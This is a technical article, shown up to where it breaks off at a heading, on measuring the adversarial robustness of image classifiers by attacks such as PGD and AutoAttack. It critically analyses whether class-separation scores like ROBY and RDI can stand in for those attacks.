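# Estimating Adversarial Robustness from Class Separation in Feature Space, Without Running Attacks

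## What is adversarial robustness, and why is it measured by attack?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, where a change too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. An altered input that the model misclassifies is called an adversarial example. Researchers normally measure robustness by attacking the model. They take test images, search for adversarial examples close to each one, and count how often the search succeeds.

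The search is slow, and its result depends on how well the researchers search. Some researchers have therefore proposed skipping it and instead measuring how tightly a model groups the images of each class in its internal representation, and how far apart it keeps the classes. The main scores of this kind are ROBY (2020) and RDI (2025). Whether such a score can replace an attack depends on what an attack measures and how far that measurement can be trusted.

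### From pixels to a decision

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers. A picture in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each. That makes 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. As Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, point out, any standard network splits into two parts. Every layer except the last forms a feature extractor, which turns the image $x$ into a feature vector $\varphi(x)$, typically a few hundred numbers long. The last layer is linear: for each class $k$ it takes a weighted sum of the features and adds a constant,

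$$z_k(x) = w_k \cdot \varphi(x) + b_k .$$

The results are the logits, the network's raw class scores. A formula then turns them into probabilities, and the model's decision is the class with the largest logit.

The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits. If "cat" scores 7.1, "dog" scores 5.6, and every other class scores less, the logit margin is 1.5. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the top two classes tie, making the logit margin zero. The input margin is the distance from an image to that boundary, which is the size of the smallest change to the image that alters the decision. The logit margin can be computed in a single pass through the network, but the input margin is much harder to compute because the feature extractor between the pixels and the logits is far from linear.

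Measuring the size of a change, or the distance between two images, requires a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of a change is the largest change to any single number, while the $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length. With an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation budget $\epsilon$ of 8/255, an attacker may shift all 3,072 colour values at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 steps. A change that uses the full budget has an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74, roughly 3.5 times the customary $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. A model is robust at an image $x$ with correct label $y$, for a given norm and budget, if it assigns $y$ to every valid image $x'$ with $\|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$. Equivalently, the model classifies $x$ correctly and the input margin at $x$ exceeds $\epsilon$.

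### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to look for a violation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard attack. As late as December 2025, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still described it as arguably the most widely used attack that works from gradients. It relies on the loss $L$, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct class. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it:

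$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives how fast the loss changes with each pixel value and in which direction, and computing it takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. In the $\ell_\infty$ version shown here, the attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ then clips any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original or outside the valid range. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget and may restart several times. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image.

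As a toy example, suppose an "image" has two pixels, $x = (0.60, 0.38)$, and a classifier without a feature extractor has logits $z_A = 3x_1 + x_2$ and $z_B = x_1 + 4x_2$. The logits are 2.18 and 2.12, so the model correctly picks A with a logit margin of 0.06. The attack starts from the image itself, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.015 and a step size of 0.01. The gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is about $(-0.97, 1.46)$, so darkening the first pixel and brightening the second both raise the loss. The first step leads to $(0.59, 0.39)$, where the logits are 2.16 and 2.15, so the model still picks A, but with a margin of only 0.01. A second step would lead to $(0.58, 0.40)$, which exceeds the budget, so the attack projects it back to $(0.585, 0.395)$. There the logits are 2.150 and 2.165, and the model picks B.

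Because this classifier is linear, its input margin can be calculated with a formula, which gives $0.06/5 = 0.012$ in $\ell_\infty$ and $0.06/\sqrt{13} \approx 0.017$ in $\ell_2$. The image is therefore robust at a budget of 0.015 in $\ell_2$ but not in $\ell_\infty$. No such formula exists for a deep network.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Researchers report one of two numbers over a whole test set. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack at a stated budget. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that end up misclassified, but papers differ on which inputs to include. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, divide by all inputs, so an image that the model got wrong before the attack adds to the rate. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation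 via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, attack only images that the model classified correctly beforehand. For example, one CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255. Its ASR is 54.2% by the first method and about 47.5% by the second.

Both numbers share a deeper problem. Suppose the attacker in the toy case had given up after one step. The record would have listed the image as robust, although an adversarial example lay within the budget. A successful attack is proof of fragility, since anyone can check the altered image, but a failed attack proves nothing. Robust accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, and the smallest successful change that an attack turns up is an upper bound on the input margin. Computing the exact value is no way out: Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues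 (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. (Certified methods bound robustness from below, often very loosely.)

The looseness of the upper bound depends on the attack. With the same network and perturbation budget, the CIFAR-10 model just mentioned had an accuracy of 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. An attack-free score that agrees with PGD therefore agrees with an upper bound whose tightness is unknown.

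Mądry and colleagues did have grounds for trusting PGD. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the losses it reached were tightly bunched, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack working from gradients would do much better. On the strength of this they built PGD into training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

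In adversarial training, the inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training of the weights $\theta$ on the images that the attack produces. This lowers accuracy on clean images (their wide network reached 95.2% with ordinary training) but greatly raises accuracy under attack. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022), a standard model with 93.0% clean accuracy fell to 0.0% under PGD at 8/255.

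### Gradient masking and the move to AutoAttack

PGD follows gradients, so a model can defeat it without being robust. In gradient masking, the gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples exist. The toy classifier needs only one change to show it. Multiply both logits by 10,000: every decision stays the same, and so does the input margin of 0.012. But the logit margin is now 600, the probability of B is so small that a computer working in single precision rounds it to zero, and the gradient vanishes with it. PGD started from the original image never moves. (The logit margin, meanwhile, has grown ten-thousandfold with no gain in robustness, which is a warning for any score built on it.)

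*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) examined a published CIFAR-10 defence on which almost every entry of the gradient was zero. A PGD variant using cross-entropy left the defence's accuracy at 79.67%, but a broader set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant made plain PGD far more effective.

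Masking can also arise unintentionally in training. Gomes trained a model on FGSM examples at 16/255. Its clean accuracy was 71.0%, but its accuracy rose to 77.0% under FGSM at 8/255 and to 88.5% at 16/255. It fell to 0.0% under PGD and 1.0% under an attack that doesn't use gradients. These are typical signs of masking, because a larger budget should not raise accuracy, and an attack without gradients should not beat one that uses them.

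Reviewers missed many such cases. Zimmermann and colleagues devised a check that keeps a defence's feature extractor but replaces its last layer with one trained so that an adversarial example is certain to exist within the budget. They then ran the attack that the defence's inventors had used. An attack that misses this example is too weak to support any claim of robustness. Eleven of thirteen published evaluations failed the check.

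In response, the field adopted AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides the margin between the correct class and a rival class by another difference of logits, so that rescaling the logits does not change the loss. FAB looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's prediction. Square Attack tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

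For 48 of 49 models from published papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. In the most extreme case, a model kept 89.48% accuracy under the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0.00% under the other version. For a model with masked gradients, measured robustness can therefore vary widely with the version of PGD, and evidence that a score tracks this robustness is only as reliable as the version used.

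RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues built on AutoAttack, sets the budget at 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ or 0.5 in $\ell_2$ for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. It excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the forward pass, because these tend to hinder attacks without adding robustness.

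In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the standard tool. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models on the leaderboard, 98 of them in the main CIFAR-10 track, where the newest model dated from 2024. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The best model had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. When Croce and colleagues described the benchmark, the leader had 66.58% robust accuracy.

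A possible successor to AutoAttack appeared in July 2026. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to ranking models at a single budget. They use attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image, then plot robust accuracy as a curve over all budgets. When they varied AutoAttack's budget, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the $\ell_2$ ranking, which supports their objection. At the standard $\ell_\infty$ budget, however, their largest ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of 13 held-out models and was weaker by 0.2 points on average.

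### What people dislike about attacks

The most obvious complaint about attacks is how much computation they take. Classifying an image takes one forward pass, while a 20-step PGD attack takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes, and more with restarts. Scionis and colleagues report that AutoAttack under $\ell_\infty$ took between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on the 13 held-back models. The model that needed the fewest passes had a robust accuracy of 0.0%, and the one that needed the most had 67.8%. AutoAttack drops an image as soon as one of its attacks succeeds, so the most robust models, which are the ones most worth measuring, need the most passes. Researchers sometimes run a reduced evaluation instead. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB as ineffective on its models and tested on a quarter of the images, and its accuracies came out about 0.5% above the leaderboard's.

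Results also depend on which attack is used and how it is implemented. Cinà and colleagues benchmarked 102 attacks, scoring each on how close it came to the best result any of them achieved. AutoAttack's version of PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. The researchers trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss, which a reader of the final robustness figure would seldom see.

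Attacks also have to be tuned. PGD needs a step size, a number of steps, a loss and a number of restarts, and a bad choice of any of them makes the model look more robust than it is. AutoAttack fixes these choices in advance, but they are not the best ones for every model. Liu and colleagues used a program to assemble ensembles of attacks and improved on the best known evaluation for 29 of 45 leading defences. For models that RobustBench excludes, someone has to design an attack by hand for the particular defence. RobustBench's maintainers consider such adaptive attacks very useful, but also very time-consuming and impossible to standardise.

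## How is class separation turned into a robustness score?

A separation score needs only ordinary test images and one pass through the network for each. The evaluator records a vector for every image at a late layer, then averages the vectors in each class to find its centre. The intra-class distance is how far the images of a class lie from its centre, and the inter-class distance is how far apart the centres are. When classes are tight and far apart, most images should lie far from a decision boundary, so an attacker should need a larger change to push one across.

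The scores differ in which layer they use and how they combine the distances. These details matter. For example, with one published version of ROBY, doubling the gaps between classes may not change the score.

### Borrowing from cluster analysis

Statisticians had ways of rating a grouping of points long before anyone worried about adversarial examples. David Davies and Donald Bouldin proposed theirs in 1979. Write $r_i$ for the mean distance of cluster $i$'s points from their centre, which serves as the cluster's radius, and $d_{ij}$ for the distance between the centres of clusters $i$ and $j$. With $K$ clusters, the Davies-Bouldin index is

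$$DB = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{r_i+r_j}{d_{ij}} .$$

For each cluster, the maximum picks out the neighbour that crowds it most. A lower index means better separation.

Peter Rousseeuw's silhouette coefficient, from 1987, is computed for each point. Let $a$ be the point's mean distance to the other members of its own cluster, and $b$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The coefficient is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which is close to 1 for a point deep inside its own cluster and negative for a point that lies closer to another cluster. The average over all points gives a score for the whole grouping.

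Both measures compare a cluster with the nearest other cluster. This suits estimating robustness, because an attacker who accepts any wrong answer only has to reach the nearest wrong class. ROBY and RDI both drop this nearest-cluster comparison, as the formulas below show.

### A class the network has never seen

Kotyan, Vargas and Matsuki (2019), in *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences*, connected a clustering measure with adversarial attacks a year before ROBY. They removed one class from the training data, trained a network on the rest, and then tested it on images of the missing class. For CIFAR-10, this meant testing a nine-class network on 6,000 images. They recorded each image's soft label, which is the list of probabilities the network assigned to the classes it was trained on.

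Their hypothesis was that a network with good general features would describe something unfamiliar consistently in terms of familiar things. A network that knows bears and zebras but not giant pandas should find roughly the same mixture of bear and zebra in every panda. The soft labels of the pandas should then form a tight cluster, and the researchers measured its tightness with what they called the Davies-Bouldin Metric:

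$$DBM = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert z_j-G\rVert^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $z_j$ is the soft label of image $j$ and $G$ is the mean of all $n$ soft labels. They repeated the procedure for every class and averaged the results, with lower values counting as better.

Despite its name, the metric uses only half of the Davies-Bouldin index. It measures the spread of one cluster and ignores the distance to any other, so a network that gave the same output for every image would get a perfect 0. Ignoring distance may also affect the results for defences. ResNet, a common type of image network, scored 0.64 on CIFAR-10, and 0.50 when Kotyan and colleagues added label smoothing, a defence that trains the network to be less than fully confident in the right class. Less confident soft labels lie closer together whether or not the features behind them have improved. Another defence, thermometer encoding,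 which replaces each pixel value with a series of 0s and 1s, made the score worse for six of the eight network types.

A ten-class dataset also requires training ten new networks, none of which is the one someone wants to use. The metric therefore rates a network design and training method, whereas ROBY and RDI rate a single trained model.

### ROBY

*ROBY* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) starts from a two-dimensional projection of the feature vectors of a ResNet101 model trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The standard model separated the ten digits into distinct groups on ordinary images but not on adversarial examples. An adversarially trained version of the model kept the groups separate on adversarial examples.

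The picture supports a link between grouping and robustness, but the standard model's classes looked well grouped until the model was attacked. ROBY normally uses only ordinary images. On those, the standard model scored 0.453 and the adversarially trained one 0.445, where lower should mean more robust. On adversarial examples, the scores were 0.475 and 0.294, a far clearer difference, but computing them requires the attack that ROBY is supposed to replace.

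The pseudocode for ROBY amounts to four steps:

1. Run the test images through every layer except the output layer, and sort the feature vectors by class.
2. For each class $k$, average the vectors to get the centre $c_k$, then average their distances from the centre to get the radius $r_k$.
3. For each pair of classes, measure the gap $d_{ij}$ between the centres and compute $v_{ij} = r_i + r_j - d_{ij}$.
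4. Rescale the pairwise values $v_{ij}$ and average them over all $K(K-1)/2$ pairs.

If each class is represented by a ball around its centre with the class's radius, the pairwise value is negative when two balls are apart, zero when they touch, and positive when they overlap. Chen and colleagues call the within-class part feature subspace aggregation (FSA) and the gap feature subspace distance (FSD). They compute ROBY in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ versions to match the norm of the attack, although a norm in feature space need not correspond to the same norm in pixel space.

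The main text of their paper contradicts the pseudocode. It defines

$$FSA_k = 1-\frac{\mathrm{norm}\big(\sum_{j} \mathrm{dist}(f_j,c_k)\big)}{n_k},$$

where $f_j$ are the feature vectors of the $n_k$ images in class $k$, and "norm" is a rescaling that the paper does not specify. With the "1 −" in front, a tighter class has a larger FSA. But the next formula still adds the two FSA values and subtracts the gap, so tightening a class would raise ROBY and make the model look less robust. In the pseudocode, the $FSA_k$ that enters the pairwise value is just the radius, and tightening a class lowers that value as intended. The "1 −" appears there only in the overall FSA, which Chen and colleagues report separately.

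The published results show that the experiments cannot have used the formulas in the main text, which reduce to $2\,FSA - FSD$ when averaged over all pairs. A lower ROBY value should mean a more robust model. Among the ten CIFAR-10 models, the one that best withstood PGD had an FSA of 0.83 and an FSD of 0.74 in the $\ell_\infty$ version, and the weakest had 0.49 and 0.36. The formulas would give 0.92 for the best model and 0.62 for the weakest, which is the wrong order. The published ROBY values are 0.29 and 0.44, which is the right order.

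The slip also appears in 夏 (2023), *深度神经网络鲁棒性评估方法*, a set of university slides on the 2022 journal version of ROBY, which still gives the formula with the "1 −". Anyone who implements ROBY from that formula gets a score whose within-class part changes in the wrong direction.

### RDI

The Robustness Difference Index is an attempt to repair ROBY. Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, also sort the test images by class and find the centres $c_k$ and radii $r_k$, always with Euclidean distance. They then average the class centres to get a common centre $c_0$, and compute

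$$IntraD=\frac1K\sum_{k} r_k,\qquad InterD=\frac1K\sum_{k}\lVert c_k-c_0\rVert,$$

$$RDI=\frac{InterD-IntraD}{\max(InterD,\,IntraD)} .$$

The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value should mean a more robust model. InterD measures how far the class centres are from their common centre, while ROBY measures how far they are from one another.

The last formula has the same form as the silhouette coefficient. The silhouette compares each image with its nearest other class and then averages the results, whereas RDI averages first and makes a single comparison. For 10,000 images, a silhouette requires about 50 million distances and RDI little more than 10,000. However, averaging first can hide a minority of badly placed images or a pair of classes that lie too close together.

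When InterD is the larger distance, RDI equals $1 - IntraD/InterD$, which is the ratio of spread to separation, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. All of the values Song and colleagues observed were positive, ranging from 0.02 for AlexNet, an old network, on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet to 0.73 for ResNet101 on MNIST. *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot* (2026) uses a similar ratio, called TDI, without subtracting it from 1. It divides the mean distance between images of the same class by the mean distance between class centres, optionally after adding random noise to the images.

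Multiplying every logit by 10,000 inflated the toy classifier's logit margin without making it more robust. The same multiplication leaves RDI unchanged because RDI is a ratio, and IntraD and InterD grow by the same factor. ROBY's final rescaling also protects it from this inflation.

Both scores group the images by the model's predicted labels. Song and colleagues argue that these reflect how the model divides up the data, while true labels do not capture its decisions. Using predictions also means that the test images don't need to be labeled. However, the scores don't account for misclassification, so a dog that the model places well within the cat class is treated like a correctly classified cat.

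Grouping images by predicted label instead of true label can change RDI substantially. Suppose a two-class model places every image at either 0 or 10 on a line, with 10% of each class at the wrong end. If images are grouped by prediction, each class is a single point and RDI is 1, the maximum. If they are grouped by true label, the centres lie at 1 and 9, IntraD is 1.8, InterD is 4, and RDI is 0.55. Song and colleagues accept that the score is meaningful only for a reasonably accurate model, but they give no accuracy threshold.

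The formulas are also undefined if the model never predicts some class, because that class then has no centre. A class that the model predicts only once has a radius of zero, which artificially improves the score. Both problems are more likely with 200 classes than with ten.

### Three classes on a line

Suppose a model has three classes with centres at 0, 4 and 10 on a line and radii of 1, 1 and 2. The common centre is at 4.67, and the class centres lie 4.67, 0.67 and 5.33 from it. InterD is therefore 3.56, IntraD is 1.33, and RDI is $(3.56-1.33)/3.56 = 0.625$.

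For ROBY, the pairwise values are $1+1-4=-2$, $1+2-6=-3$ and $1+2-10=-7$. Song and colleagues describe the remaining step, rescaling, as min-max normalisation, which subtracts the smallest value in a list from every entry and divides the result by the difference between the largest and smallest values. This turns the three values into 1, 0.8 and 0, so ROBY is 0.60.

Doubling all the gaps moves the centres to 0, 8 and 20 and raises RDI to 0.81. The pairwise values for ROBY fall to −6, −9 and −17, a large improvement, but rescaling turns them into 1, 0.73 and 0, so ROBY only drops to 0.58. Stretching the gaps further would never bring ROBY below 0.55.

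Song and colleagues describe a version of ROBY that rescales even more, applying min-max normalisation to the radii and the gaps as well as to the pairwise values. The table gives both versions and the Davies-Bouldin index for four arrangements of the classes. Higher values are better only for RDI.

| Class centres | Radii | RDI | ROBY, only pairwise values rescaled | ROBY, everything rescaled | Davies-Bouldin index |
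|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 10 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.625 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0, 8, 20 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0, 4, 10 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| 0, 2, 10 | 1, 1, 2 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.79 |

Min-max normalisation always gives one pair a 0 and another a 1, whatever the actual distances are. With three classes, only one pair is left to vary, so ROBY always falls between 0.33 and 0.67. Ten classes have 45 pairs and a much wider range. A more serious problem, with any number of classes, is that adding the same amount to every pairwise value doesn't change ROBY. In the third row, every class is tighter by 0.5, and ROBY is still exactly 0.60. The score therefore measures how unevenly the pairs are separated, but not how well they are separated overall.

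In the extreme case, all classes are equally tight and equally far apart. All pairwise values are then equal, so the normalisation divides zero by zero and the ROBY score is undefined.

The last row is a problem for RDI too. The middle class has moved from 4 to 2, so its ball now touches that of the first class, which presumably makes it easier for an attacker to turn one into the other. Yet RDI rises from 0.625 to 0.67, and ROBY improves from 0.60 to 0.43. RDI rises because the middle class was almost at the common centre and is now 2 away from it. ROBY improves because the crowded pair already had the worst possible value, 1, while another pair's value has improved. Only the Davies-Bouldin index, which is based on each class's worst neighbour, gets worse.

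Song and colleagues make three objections to ROBY, and the example helps to judge them. One is that ROBY normalises within each model, so its values are not comparable between models. The table supports this objection, which is serious because the score is meant to compare models.

They also object that ROBY mixes image-to-centre distances with the gaps between centres. They argue that the two parts carry unequal weight because the gaps tend to be larger. This objection is less convincing. With two classes, the distance from each centre to the common centre is exactly half the gap, so $InterD - IntraD = -v_{12}/2$. The numerator of the RDI formula is therefore ROBY's pairwise value multiplied by a constant. With more classes, RDI gives the gaps more weight than ROBY does. For ten classes at equal distances from each other, InterD is 0.67 times the gap, compared with 0.5 times for two classes.

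Their remaining objection is that the many normalisations slow ROBY down. But rescaling a list of numbers takes very little work. The number of class pairs is a more likely cause, since it grows from 45 with ten classes to 19,900 with 200.

### Which layer do the scores read?

ROBY uses the feature vector just before the output layer. 夏 lists access to this vector as a condition for using the method, so ROBY can't be applied to a model available only through an interface that returns its answers.

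It is less clear which layer RDI uses. Song and colleagues write that they use the penultimate layer, but also that each vector has as many entries as the model has classes. These statements don't both fit the networks they tested, since a standard ResNet50 has 2,048 features before its last layer and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. A vector of ten numbers suggests the logits, or possibly the probabilities computed from them. The pseudocode supports this reading, as it takes the vectors directly from the model's output. Confirming which layer the published values come from would require checking the released code.

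RDI can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed from the features or the logits. Suppose a network has two features, $u$ and $v$, and its last layer ignores $v$, giving the logits $u$ and $-u$. All images have $u = 1$ in the first class and $u = -1$ in the second. In each class, half the images have $v = 3$ and half have $v = -3$. In feature space, each image is 3 from its class centre, and each class centre is only 1 from the common centre, so RDI is −0.67. In the logits, all images of a class coincide, so RDI is 1.

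In this case the score computed from the logits is more sensible, because no change in $v$ can affect the decision. But using logits makes the score depend on the number of classes. Suppose an image's logits are 10 for its own class and 0 for all others, plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every entry. With ten classes, RDI is about 0.67. With 200 classes, the noise adds up over 200 entries and RDI falls to about −0.29, even though the model still classifies practically every image correctly. Song and colleagues found lower values on their datasets with 100 and 200 classes and attributed this to more ambiguous decision boundaries, but the number of entries may explain part of the drop.

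*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a later toolkit for testing robustness, computes a score from penultimate-layer features that is also called RDI but uses a different formula. It replaces the distances to the common centre with distances between pairs of class centres, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. For the three classes at 0, 4 and 10, this version gives 0.80, while the original gives 0.625. When the middle class moves to 2 and touches its neighbour, the score stays at 0.80 because the middle class moves as far from one neighbour as it moves towards the other.

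## Why should distance in feature space say anything about distance in input space?

The argument for separation scores is that when classes are tightly clustered and far apart, most images lie far from any decision boundary. *RDI* therefore equates a higher score with a larger average distance from the images to the boundary.

The gaps between classes are distances between feature vectors, but the attacker's budget limits the distance between images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ROBY uses the distribution of the data in feature space and does not calculate the distance to the boundary. To infer one distance from the other, an evaluator would have to know how strongly the feature extractor magnifies a small change to an image, which neither ROBY nor RDI measures.

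### From logit margin to input margin

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. If a network's logits have Lipschitz constant $L$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, a change $\delta$ to the image moves the logit vector by at most $L\|\delta\|_2$.

For the decision to change, some rival logit has to catch up with the largest one. The most efficient way is for the largest logit to fall and the rival to rise by the same amount $t$. The gap between them then shrinks by $2t$, while the list of logits moves only $\sqrt{t^2+t^2}=\sqrt2\,t$. So the gap can shrink by at most $\sqrt2$ times the distance that the logits move, which is at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|_2$. Until this reaches the logit margin, the decision cannot change:

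$$\text{input margin} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{logit margin}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves this bound and uses it to certify predictions. In the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the $\sqrt2$ becomes 2.

With a logit margin of 5 and $L=5$, no change smaller than 0.71 can alter the decision, which covers the usual $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. If $L=100$ instead, the guarantee shrinks to 0.035, so an evaluator who sees only the logit margin can't distinguish the two networks.

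In the two-pixel classifier from the attack example, the logits have a Lipschitz constant of about 4.62 and the logit margin is 0.06, so the bound guarantees an input margin of at least 0.0092. The true input margin is 0.0166. The bound is lower because it assumes that the logits change at their maximum rate and in the direction that closes the logit margin fastest, and no input change does both in this classifier.

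Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats the last layer separately. If $i$ is the predicted class and $L_\varphi$ is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor alone, then

$$\text{input margin} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{L_\varphi}\,\min_{j\neq i}\frac{z_i-z_j}{\|w_i-w_j\|_2}.$$

The two-pixel classifier has no feature extractor, so $L_\varphi=1$, and this version gives exactly 0.0166. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space because the last layer is linear, and that the fraction on the right is the exact distance from the feature vector to that boundary. The input margin is therefore at least the feature-space distance to the nearest boundary divided by $L_\varphi$, the most that the feature extractor can stretch a change.

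This makes the argument for separation scores precise. Tight classes that are far apart make the numerator large, but they give no information about $L_\varphi$.

### How much do real networks stretch?

The stretch can be very large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) plots how the logit margin of a standard ResNet-56 falls between a CIFAR-10 image and the decision boundary. The margin starts at 10.2 and reaches zero within an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07, an average drop of roughly 146 per unit of distance. The comparison network is designed to keep $L$ at 1 or below, and it certifies a radius of about 0.24 around the image with a logit margin of only 0.34. Its margin is thirty times smaller, but its boundary is guaranteed to be more than three times as far away.

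A small $L$ guarantees robustness, but a large $L$ doesn't prove fragility, and for ordinary networks the guarantee is very loose. On a small network with standard training, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median radius of 0.012, while the smallest changes that an attack found had a median size of 0.97. Most of this eighty-fold gap came from their estimate of $L$. *LiST* (2026) notes that computing the exact constant is NP-hard. An easier method is to multiply the constants of the individual layers, as if every layer stretched the same direction the most. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that this made the result about 40 times too loose. Using the constant for the region around each image instead of the whole input space would have tightened it by only another factor of 1.13. When they included the bound in training, the median certified radius rose to 1.02.

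Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, proves a local version of the bound, in which the Lipschitz constant has to hold only within some radius of the image. His training method has one term that raises the logit margin and another that rewards stable predictions under mild noise and blur. He uses both because the guaranteed radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the local constant, but he warns that stability under sampled noise does not guarantee a small worst-case constant. CLEVER, an attack-free measure from 2018, tries to estimate the local constant from random samples. Brau and colleagues point out that standard attention layers, which vision transformers use, have no finite Lipschitz constant over unrestricted inputs.

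Even a loose certificate gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack gives an upper bound, but a separation score gives neither.

### Better scores for the same classifier

Two small examples show what can happen when a score ignores the stretch.

In the first example, each input is a single number. One class has inputs at 0.05 and 0.15, and the other at −0.05 and −0.15. The network computes one feature, $u=\tanh(kx)$, an S-shaped function that levels off at 1 and −1, and its logits are $u$ and $-u$. For any positive $k$, the decision boundary is at zero, so the input margins are 0.05 and 0.15.

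With $k=1$, the curve is almost straight over this range. The first class has features of 0.050 and 0.149, so its centre is at 0.099 and its radius is 0.049. The other class is the mirror image, and RDI is 0.50. With $k=100$, the curve is so steep that both inputs of the first class have features of almost exactly 1.

| | $k=1$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| RDI (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.99995 |
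| Davies-Bouldin index (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.00005 |
| Logit margin of the nearer inputs | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Lipschitz constant of the logits | 1.4 | 141 |
| Input margin that the bound guarantees them | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| Their true input margin | 0.050 | 0.050 |

RDI goes from mediocre to nearly perfect, although no input is farther from the boundary. The Davies-Bouldin index is wrong in the same way, even though it did better than ROBY and RDI on the crowded classes on a line. The logit margin grows twentyfold, but the Lipschitz constant grows a hundredfold, so the guarantee becomes five times weaker. Computing RDI from the logits makes no difference, because the logits are the feature and its negative.

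The second example affects only scores computed from the penultimate layer, such as ROBY. Suppose we insert an invertible matrix $A$ after the feature extractor and replace the last layer's weights $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The logits don't change, because $WA^{-1}A\varphi(x)+b=W\varphi(x)+b$. The two networks therefore agree on every image, and any adversarial example works equally well on both, but their feature vectors can be very different.

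For instance, the earlier network with features $u$ and $v$ had an RDI of −0.67 because $v$ varied so widely within each class. Suppose its last layer gives $v$ a small weight, so that the logits are $u+0.1v$ and $-(u+0.1v)$. This doesn't change the features or their RDI. Now suppose $A$ divides $v$ by 100 and the last layer multiplies the result by 10 instead of 0.1. The logits stay the same, but the radius of each class falls from 3 to 0.03 and RDI rises to 0.97.

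Changing distances in feature space doesn't always require an extra layer. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. In a simple chain of such layers, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 makes the unit's output 100 times larger without changing any decision. Two networks that compute the same function can therefore receive different scores.

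Networks are not normally trained to mislead RDI, and standard training may give them similar scales. A separation score could then track robustness quite well in practice. But this would be an empirical pattern in the networks tested, which no geometric law guarantees, and it could fail for a new architecture or training method.

### Neural collapse

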